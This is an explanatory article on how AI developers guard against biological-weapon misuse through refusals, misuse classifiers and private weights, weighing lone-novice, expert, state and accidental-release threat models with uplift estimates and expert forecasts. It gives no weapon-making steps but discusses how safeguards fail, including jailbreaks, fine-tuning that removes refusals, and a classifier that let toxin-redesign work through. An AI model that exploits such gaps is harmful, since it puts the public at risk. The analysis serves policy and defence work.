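# AI safeguards against biological weapons and the lone-novice threat model: refusals, misuse classifiers and limits on model weights

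## Four sources of biological risk and three kinds of AI safeguard

AI developers rely mainly on three safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, meaning a pathogen or toxin prepared to harm people, animals or crops. They train a model to decline dangerous requests (refusals). They run a second AI system that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what looks dangerous (misuse classifiers). Some also keep a model's parameters, called its weights, on their own servers instead of publishing them. Many of the current safeguards date from 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several large developers added protections to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

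Novices were the main concern from the start. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes abuse of the company's Claude service, acknowledges that the safeguards on its 2025 models were directed mostly at novices who might recreate known bioweapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists keeping weapons capabilities "out of novices' hands" among its aims. But others could also start an outbreak, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls help for non-experts "far from the only scenario". A safeguard that works against one kind of person may do nothing about another. Which sources of harm developers designed these measures against, and which the measures miss, depends on what each source already has and what a model could add.

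### What each source already has

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, hands-on laboratory skill, materials, somewhere to work, and the intent to do it.

A lone novice is one person with little or no biology training who wants to cause mass harm and asks an AI model for help. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organization GovAI, has the closest formal counterpart. It describes one to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, working from a basic setup at home on $10,000 to $1 million. Anthropic used a similar cutoff in 2025, people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). "Novice" covers a fairly wide range, from someone who has never held a pipette to a graduate in a neighboring science.

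An expert insider is a trained scientist who misuses legitimate access to laboratories and materials. Many scientists have the necessary skills and access, but almost none want to do harm. The usual example of an expert insider is Bruce Ivins, the US Army biodefense researcher whom the FBI suspected of mailing the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. The term "lone wolf" can be confusing in this literature. Righetti applies it to any individual or group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, and gives Ivins as an example. That definition can include both lone novices and expert insiders, who differ greatly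 in skills and access.

A state program is a government's organized effort to develop biological weapons. It can hire experts and build laboratories, but budgets have varied widely, and not every program is highly capable. Righetti cites estimates of $30 million for South Africa's program, $80 million for Iraq's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. Intent is also harder to identify in a program than in one person. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers at the Soviet organization Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a program could ask a chatbot questions in good faith. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programs.

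Accidental release is an unintended infection or escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. The people involved have the training, materials and facilities to work with pathogens, and they do not intend to hurt anyone. *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization's guidance in classing this as "biosafety" and reserving "biosecurity" for deliberate harm by someone inside or outside a laboratory. The four categories overlap because an accident is an event, while the other three sources are actors. For example, the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was an accident at a Soviet military site.

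Terrorist organizations fit none of the four well. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate Righetti quotes. Its lead bioweapons researcher was a virologist with a doctorate. A group like that is probably closer to a small state program than to a person working alone with a chatbot.

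### What a model could add

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other sources, such as internet search. An uplift study gives one group of participants a model and another only the internet, then compares how they perform. The comparison group matters because much of biology is already online, in protocols, teaching materials and videos, and a chatbot that only repeats it adds little. Researchers who test AI assistance with actual weapons development risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that they therefore often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Anthropic's threat analysts use "uplift" more loosely, for how much more harm an actor did with AI than they would have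 done without it, which the analysts judge after the fact and without a control group.

The same model can give two people very different uplift. Righetti considers a hypothetical future system that coaches people in laboratory work. It raises the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who could make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11%, and the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could do so from about 20% to 40%. The doctorate holders gain more in percentage points, but the calculation assumes only 150,000 of them and about 20 million graduates. The system would therefore add some 30,000 newly capable doctorate holders and 2 million newly capable graduates. These figures are one forecaster's assumptions, and nobody has measured them. A person could use them to justify worrying about either group, depending on whether headcount or existing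 skill seems the better guide to danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes whether novices or people with expertise benefit more as still under debate.

The risk also depends on the kind of AI. A general chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns mainly from text and answers in ordinary language. A biological design tool is a specialized model that learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and helps scientists design new proteins or other biological material. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to get and use, for everyone from individuals to states, while design tools mostly let already sophisticated groups attempt things they could not do before.

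Design tools are hard to use. The Transformer article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and could make little of the results. But these tools have few safeguards. Most are open-weight, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguard.

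Sandbrink's division was clearer in 2023 than it is now. AI agents can operate specialized tools for a user and explain the output in plain language, which reduces the need for expertise. General models themselves have also become much better at biology. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A chatbot that capable may raise the ceiling of harm as well as lower the barriers to misuse.

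### Where each safeguard acts, and what it needs

A refusal is a trained behavior in which a model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of requests they should decline or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Because the behavior is part of the model, it remains when someone else runs a copy on their own computer. It works only if the request looks dangerous and the training stays intact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that has published a taxonomy of biological safeguards, cautions that such training changes a model's surface behavior but not its underlying ability. Further training can therefore undo the refusals.

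A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous, based on examples and written rules about what to allow. Sometimes the user gets a fallback instead of a refusal, as when a classifier is triggered on Fable 5 and the request passes to Opus 5, a less capable model. Because a classifier sits between the model and the user, it works only with a hosted model, one that people reach through the developer's or a partner's servers, and only when it can read the requests.

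Both refusals and classifiers also depend on guessing the user's intent, which is hard in biology because much of the research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both medicine and weapons. Scientists who make live vaccines must first grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. The same question about either subject could come from a hospital, a university or someone who intends harm.

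Intent is easiest to guess in the least capable people. Anthropic observes that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, since a careful one would hide it. An expert insider asks questions in the same professional language as their colleagues, and a laboratory accident involves no malicious intent to detect. Anthropic describes two cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude to redesign toxins for state-supported research, and its classifier let most of the work through. The company says this was "by design", because it had built the classifier to keep information about known, catastrophic weapons from novices. It does not allege that the scientists meant harm, and it concludes that a classifier alone cannot both permit the good uses and prevent the bad ones in fields this technical.

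Developers can avoid part of the problem by blocking whole subjects, whoever is asking. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It narrowed the block in August 2026 but kept it for dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This approach addresses more than the novice threat because it also withholds the model's help from professionals, including legitimate biologists. To restore their access, Anthropic proposes a trusted access program, which gives vetted users capabilities that remain blocked for the public. The developer then has to guess who is sending a message instead of what the message means.

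The third safeguard is to withhold a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes them (open weights), people can download the model, run it privately and modify it. The developer then can't see their requests, require a classifier or recall the copies. Keeping the weights private lets the developer keep refusals and classifiers in place, though people can still put questions to the hosted model. This measure treats every user alike, so it doesn't require guessing at intent, but it does require good security against theft and depends on nobody else publishing a model of similar ability. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that as training gets cheaper, other developers may produce equally capable models with no safeguards, which could make protections on private models obsolete.

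### Four sources against three measures

In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis (2024) compares deliberate misuse with laboratory accidents and finds that some safeguards apply to both and others to only one. Batalis asks policymakers to specify which scenario a measure is for before they adopt it. Following that advice for AI safeguards means considering each pairing of risk source and safeguard separately.

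| | Refusals | Misuse classifiers | Withholding model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Will the request look dangerous enough for the model to decline? | Can a filter stop a determined beginner without also stopping students and doctors? | Is a comparable model already free to download? |
| Expert insider | What separates a misuser's question from a colleague's? | How much does a block cost someone who already knows the methods? | Would an open biological design tool be more use than a chatbot anyway? |
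| State program | Does a refusal matter to a government with its own specialists? | Can a filter recognize one ordinary-looking piece of a large program? | Could the state train or steal a model of its own? |
| Accidental release | What is there to refuse when nobody intends harm? | Would a block reduce risky experiments, or only advice about them? | Does it make any difference to a laboratory's safety? |

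Experts disagree about which source of risk deserves the most attention, and some doubt that the safeguards matter much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the untrained individual as a central concern. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he warns that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Hersman and Nelson, writing in Time in early 2026, argue that the field is "overly focused" on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and has under-examined states and organized groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records other experts' argument that the need for equipment and regulated materials, and the difficulty of laboratory work, still limit what a novice can do, however much a chatbot can explain.

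## The case for guarding first against an untrained individual

People who put the lone novice first are concerned with what happens once a capable model is cheap and open to everyone. They argue that a lack of expertise has kept most people who want mass killing from attempting it with a pathogen, that AI can supply that expertise to millions of people, and that individuals acting alone are hard to deter. None of them claims that novices are the most dangerous people today, and on most estimates novices are close to the least dangerous.

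### How the attacker became a lone novice

Anthropic's chief executive made an early version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could fill in the steps of a biological attack that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that within two to three years models might fill in all of them, which "could greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large attack. The written testimony does not single out a lone novice, but TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) paraphrased Amodei as warning about help for "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors".

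Amodei had been warning about AI and bioweapons for years (Fortune, 2026), but *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, was more specific and described the attacker. It starts from a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave some 25 years earlier, that new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely occur together, because a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. Amodei allows for exceptions such as Bruce Ivins and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Neither they nor Aum Shinrikyo used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

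A sufficiently good model would "break the correlation between ability and motive". The "disturbed loner", who today might carry out a school shooting, would gain a virologist's capability without the virologist's reasons to refrain. Amodei worries mainly about a model guiding someone through the process, rather than about facts a person could look up. He compares this to a technical support line talking someone through a computer repair, but the model's help would last weeks or months and would be available whenever a step went wrong.

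Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who co-founded the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has made a similar case based on how many people could cause a pandemic. The subtitle of his paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* refers to "a Future in which Thousands Can Release New Pandemics". SecureBio has also supplied some of the evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, work with SecureBio showed that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top-performing virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The test measures answers to questions, though, and a novice would still have to carry out the advice by hand.

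Proponents say less about the claim that lone individuals are hard to deter. Amodei argues that a loner's motives can change "for any reason or no reason", so the threat of punishment would have little effect. Righetti collects relevant findings from terrorism research. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and a contagious weapon would have risked killing their own supporters. Someone who acts alone has fewer allies to protect. One study of attackers in the United States found that lone actors went an average of 1,900 days between a first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups, although it is unclear how much illegal activity filled that time. In another study, however, 76% of lone actors leaked something about their plans, so noticing them may be easier than deterring them.

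Righetti gives the clearest reason for guarding against novices first, which is that AI makes the most difference to them. Skilled individuals and moderately funded groups can plausibly make a dangerous pathogen already, so a chatbot may improve their prospects only a little. Untrained people almost certainly can't, so nearly all the danger they would pose with a model's help would be new.

OpenAI had a similar priority in June 2025. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company expected its coming models to be capable of "novice uplift" unless it added safeguards. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company was less concerned with wholly new threats than with "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". He also wanted detection to reach "near perfection", and said that even an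 error rate of one in 100,000 would not be good enough. Such a strict standard makes sense if the danger is a single person among a very large number of users.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) names two kinds of misuser, people with minimal expertise and "highly skilled actors". The default it describes for the general public is aimed at novices. On dual-use topics, OpenAI trains its models to give high-level insights that an expert can use but withhold the detail a novice would need. This is a practical argument for guarding against novices first, since withholding detail most hinders people who cannot supply it themselves and does much less to stop those who can.

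### The actor named in the rules

The US government adopted a version of this view in October 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on the most powerful models, defined partly by their potential to substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, the companies' own frameworks have provided most of the detail. Each sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

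Anthropic's policy in 2025 had two CBRN thresholds. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons. CBRN-4 covered help to "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", which could include designing novel weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the safeguards tied to CBRN-3 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold.

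The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. A model is rated High if it could give meaningful help to "novice actors with basic relevant training" in creating biological or chemical threats. It is rated Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI does not release a High model until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

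Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets its CBRN level at significant help to actors with low to medium resources, without specifying their training. A trained biologist working alone on a small budget could fall under that wording, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are clearly written for people with less training.

The definition of a novice varies across these texts. Amodei's loner is a person of "average knowledge and ability". The person in the company thresholds has a science degree or some relevant training, so is rarer and closer to success. The thresholds also leave open how many novices a model must help. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, which makes the threshold too vague for a test result to settle whether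 a model has crossed it.

Experts and states appear mostly at the upper levels. That ordering assumes that models will help beginners make known weapons before they help specialists make new ones. In practice, a developer can address both concerns at the lower level. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that OpenAI named both novice uplift and "expert enhancement" as routes to misuse when it treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The model's potential to help novices triggers the safeguards, which then cover every user.

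### Putting numbers on the lone attacker

In a report for GovAI, Righetti tries to estimate how much harm crossing a threshold would cause. The report covers a single scenario, in which a lone wolf, in Righetti's broad sense of the term, makes a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as the police, the yearly rate at which such people would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

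The table gives Righetti's central values for the first four, today and in a scenario with the AI laboratory coach described earlier. The bottom row is their product.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (today → with AI) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
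| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (today → with AI) | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Approximate share of attack risk (today → with AI) | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

For today's world, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make and release a known virus, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. Very few of them would want to. If the rates in the table also held for people who lack the ability, two or three people in the world would start such a project each year and almost all would fail. Righetti puts the chance that a release takes off at about 20%, and the average toll of a resulting epidemic at 2.5 million deaths. The result is a 0.15% chance per year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, or roughly one every 670 years, and about 2,000 expected deaths a year. The 90% range for deaths runs from 146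 to 35,000. (These are results from 100,000 simulated runs, so the central values do not multiply through exactly.)

The AI scenario assumes that a model has no safeguards and passes two tests. In a three-month controlled trial, it raises graduates' success at making an influenza virus by the ten percentage points in the table, and a panel of judges with national security backgrounds rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the number of capable people rises to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1%, and expected deaths to 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. If AI also helped people identify new viruses with epidemic potential, expected deaths would reach about 52,000 a year.

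The bottom row of the table bears most directly on the novice argument. On Righetti's figures, trained biologists account for around three quarters of today's risk from lone attackers, although they are less than 0.1% of the people in the model. With the AI coach, people without doctorates account for almost four fifths of that risk. So the model supports worrying about novices only if AI raises their success as much as it does in the scenario. If it doesn't, trained biologists remain the main danger even among lone attackers.

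Some of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that better odds would attract more people, which doubles the rate at which graduates and others try. Without the doubling, the yearly risk would be about 0.7% instead of a little over 1%. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, but they would exceed 100,000 if one graduate in a million also tried each year. A chatbot's effect on the risk therefore depends heavily on how many people want to use it this way, which no test of the chatbot can measure.

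Other assumptions are easier to overlook. Righetti holds the practical obstacles constant in the AI scenario, on the assumption that two opposite effects roughly cancel out. Righetti also assumes that a release by a self-taught amateur is as likely to become an epidemic as one by a virologist, which the report's reviewers disputed. The death toll is based on natural epidemics, because nobody has ever caused an epidemic deliberately.

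Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were close to Righetti's for today's risk and lower for the AI scenario, at a 0.6% yearly chance and 8,000 expected deaths. But they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates before answering, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

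Righetti concludes that the risk would call for "action, but not overreaction". The additional 12,000 deaths a year would cost about $100 billion at the value US agencies place on a life, enough to count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Righetti also says that tens of thousands of expected deaths have to be weighed against other public health priorities, including natural pandemics. Amodei makes a stronger case, writing of casualties "potentially in the millions or more". The two claims are compatible, since a small yearly chance of millions of deaths averages out to thousands a year.

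### What experts expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a larger group without first showing them anyone's estimates. The sample was 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how their answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

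The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but o3 turned out to have done it already. Taken at face value, the experts' answers meant that the risk had risen fivefold by the time they answered.

Their estimate of what safeguards could do has been just as influential. The researchers asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert's forecast was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline, when participants also assumed that governments required frontier models' weights to stay private, that developers protected those models against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), and that major economies required companies selling made-to-order DNA to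 screen customers and orders. This drop reflects all three measures together, and DNA screening would apply even to an attacker who never used a chatbot. The experts were also forecasting what would happen if the measures were in place, and the survey did not test whether any of them works.

A second survey makes the fivefold jump look less reliable. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the troubleshooting test. Their median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the people were different and the question was slightly broader, but the test result does not seem to have made this group much more alarmed. The respondents then learned that a laboratory trial with mid-2025 models had found no significant benefit to novices.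 Among the 65 who gave a second forecast, the median fell to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their forecast, 30 keeping it the same and nine raising it.

Their median forecast would rise to 0.7%, however, if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The forecast risk would thus rise much less than fivefold even if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. This fits Righetti's model, in which other obstacles remain after the laboratory work gets easier.

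Neither survey isolates the risk from lone novices. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, and a question about any human-caused epidemic also covers those caused by states and trained scientists. The first survey and the GovAI model also do not confirm each other independently, because Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its answers to set several of the model's values.

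### Expertise, motive and patience

The best-supported step in the argument is that expertise matters today. Righetti cites a 2024 panel of 12 experts who gave novices at most a 5% chance of making a virus and highly skilled people 55% to 75%. Other estimates are lower for both groups but still show a wide gap. At the extremes, some specialists told Righetti that a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own field, while others said that most novices could manage with online courses. If the second group is right, the barrier that AI is supposed to remove is already mostly gone, and something else must explain why attacks are rare.

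That other explanation would be motive, and Amodei and Righetti disagree about it more than their shared conclusion suggests. Amodei suspects that the people most able to cause a pandemic are the least likely to want one. Righetti assumes the reverse and gives biologists with doctorates ten times the rate of graduates, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, which makes the effort more attractive. If Amodei is right, AI brings together ability and motive, which have so far stayed separate. If Righetti is right, a small number of trained people already have both, and the case for guarding first against novices depends on there being so many more of them.

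The data don't show which of these views is right. Righetti found about two historical cases of people with science degrees who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, then considered rates for serial killers, mass shooters and would-be assassins of US presidents. In the first expert survey, estimates for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million people a year. Public records probably miss plots that failed early. Known US cases involving the poison ricin average about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was above ten. Government agencies may know more, but anyone else's estimate of how many people would try is close to a guess, and estimates of expected deaths that depend on it are no more reliable.

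Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen raised, is that disturbed people may not make a biological weapon even if they can. A contagious weapon is hard to aim and may infect the attacker. It also doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and the months of careful work may take more patience than they have.

From terrorist case studies and surveys, Righetti estimates that about a third of those who put in a month of effort would continue to three months, and 8% to a year. In the forecasts that Righetti combines, graduates who keep going for at least six months account for about 85% of all expected graduate successes. An AI coach that still left a year's work would therefore help few of the people Amodei has in mind. To change the risk very much, it would have to help beginners finish within three to six months, which is harder than answering virology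 questions well.

Amodei replies that some attackers do have patience, citing the September 11 hijackers. They had an organization behind them, so his reply holds better for terrorist groups than for disturbed loners. He also argues that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". That is a good reason to keep safeguards against a rare event, and he says he would bet against attacks occurring as soon as they become widely possible. But the argument applies equally to a trained virologist, who would need little help from a chatbot.

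## The case that experts, states and accidents are the larger danger

People who think AI developers guard against the wrong person point out that a trained virologist, a government weapons program or a busy pathogen laboratory already has most of what a novice would want from a chatbot. Few of them have tried to show with numbers that experts, states or accidents are the larger danger. The best-known critique makes the narrower complaint that hardly anyone is looking at these other threats.

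### Why a virus is a poor stand-in

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) are glad that AI companies take pandemics seriously, but object that the companies and their advisers are "overly focused" on one scenario, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and so leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank.

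Hersman and Nelson open with a demonstration from 2023, when Rocco Casagrande took a dozen test tubes to a briefing beside the White House. By Casagrande's account, the tubes held ingredients for a pandemic agent and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. They use the story to show how far the barriers have fallen. But Casagrande is a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, so the episode is better evidence of what an expert can get from a chatbot than of what a beginner can.

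Hersman and Nelson develop their argument about weapons further than their argument about attackers. They argue that a reassuring result on whether a model could help cause a pandemic does not cover lesser weapons, because making sarin, an improvised explosive or a biological agent that does not spread between people has little technically in common with making a contagious virus. A model could do badly on virology and still be useful for one of the others, so each needs its own test. They criticize some companies for publishing pandemic results without saying whether the same models could assist a chemical or explosive attack. Anthropic's and OpenAI's written thresholds do cover chemical weapons, so the gap is mostly in testing and publication.

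Hersman and Nelson also worry that someone who asks a model about explosives today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and that a company watching only for pandemic weapons would miss the warning. This is a good reason to monitor more kinds of request, whoever makes them.

The argument for testing chemical weapons separately does less to change the ranking of attackers, because a loner, a cult or an army could carry out a chemical attack. Hersman and Nelson call the neglected threats "more probable", but they don't estimate how probable, and they treat these threats as smaller than a pandemic. A person who ranks threats by expected deaths could accept everything they say about testing and still put contagious viruses first.

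### How risk multiplies along a chain

Nelson had approached the ranking more formally six years earlier. In *Who should we fear more*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater risk comes from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones. They model a biological event as the end of a chain of N steps, starting with intent, and an actor must pass every step. If the chance of passing each step is p, the chance of completing the chain is p<sup>N</sup>, and a group of n such actors can expect n × p<sup>N</sup> successes. More powerful actors have a higher p. They also assume that power follows a power law, meaning that weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare.

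A weaker actor's disadvantage grows with the number of steps. An actor who is half as likely as another to pass each step is a quarter as likely to complete two steps and one thirty-second as likely to complete five.

The numbers in the table below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. In this example, 1,000 novices, ten trained scientists and one state program all try to cause an outbreak.

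| | Number who try | Chance of passing each step | Expected successes, five steps | Expected successes, two steps | Expected successes, five steps, if AI raises novices' chance to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Trained scientists | 10 | 50% | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| State program | 1 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With five steps, the one state program accounts for about 65% of the expected successes and the 1,000 novices for about 1%. With two steps, the novices account for 75%. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern more generally. If an event occurs, a powerful actor is more likely to have caused it, even though weaker actors are far more numerous, but weaker actors can become the more likely cause as the number of steps falls.

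AI could shorten the chain by doing a step for the user, or it could improve the user's chances at each step. The last column shows why the second possibility so alarms people who prioritize the novice threat. Going from 10% to 25% per step makes a novice almost 100 times as likely to finish, because the improvement compounds. A scientist who starts at 50% could become at most 32 times as likely to finish, and only by becoming certain to pass every step. The state program could not even double its chances. This model of the chain therefore implies that weak actors have the most to gain from AI, even though powerful actors are the main danger before it.

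That result depends on AI helping with every step. Sandberg and Nelson warned that their conclusion might not hold if one step was much harder than the others, as Montague (2023) points out in a paper on biotechnology misuse. Such a step could favor either side. If the other steps are easy by comparison, the chain is in effect one step long, and the number of people trying matters more. But suppose one laboratory step defeats all but one novice in 10,000, while trained people manage it as before. The 1,000 novices could then expect at most 0.1 successes, even if AI made the other four steps certain, and they would again fall behind both the scientists and the state.

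Righetti's estimates for lone attackers show a similar reversal once a capable AI coach exists, but they exclude states, so they can't be used to judge whether novices would also overtake governments. Sandberg and Nelson's model includes states, but it compares how likely different actors are to cause an event and does not estimate how many people would die. It also requires an estimate of how many actors would try, which is mostly guesswork for states as much as for lone attackers.

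### Harm that needs no attacker

An accidental release requires no intent and starts with a pathogen already in a laboratory, so it doesn't require most of the steps an attack does. This is the simplest reason to expect accidents more often than attacks.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments of AI risk have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to errors. GovAI expects AI to make biological work faster and more common, and more people to attempt more ambitious experiments. Some of them would be in what it calls a gray zone of hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories that handle dangerous material without proper safety systems, and whose intentions are harmless or unclear. A hobbyist in this group might have no more training than a lone novice and mean no harm. Accidents also overlap with the danger of state programs,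 since GovAI counts illicit weapons work among the documented sources of laboratory accidents.

GovAI describes accidents as more frequent than misuse but usually less severe, and does not claim that they are the worst danger overall. Whether they are therefore depends on the very few accidents that might start a pandemic, and experts disagree about those. The think tank CNAS (2024) judged that policymakers had historically underrated the risks from well-intentioned scientists doing routine work, and said that COVID-19 may have begun with a laboratory incident. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) describes the chance of a catastrophic mishap as "hotly debated". Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID response, told Axios that only "a very small tweak" separates engineering a virus for gene therapy from making it more harmful. Jha has since founded a company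 that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Blocking some actors and deterring others

Even a perfect ranking of dangers would not settle where to put safeguards, because a measure that stops one kind of attacker may hardly affect another. In an August 2026 report on this problem, Steph Guerra and colleagues at RAND, an American research nonprofit, sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) gives the fullest account of the report.

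The team found a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. A lone person with little training depends on outside information and materials, so cutting those off may be enough to stop an attack. Threats may have much less effect on such a person, as with ideologically driven groups, which RAND considers fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. A state program is hard to block because it has its own scientists and suppliers, but it can be easier to deter because its leaders have a country to lose.

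RAND proposes nine overlapping measures, so that an attacker who gets past one may still face another. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures aim to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. The information measures cover open biological tools and datasets as well as chatbots. Guerra told Axios that tiered access could let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data without leaving it open to everyone. For detection, RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs, since each may be unable to recognise a threat from its own records alone.

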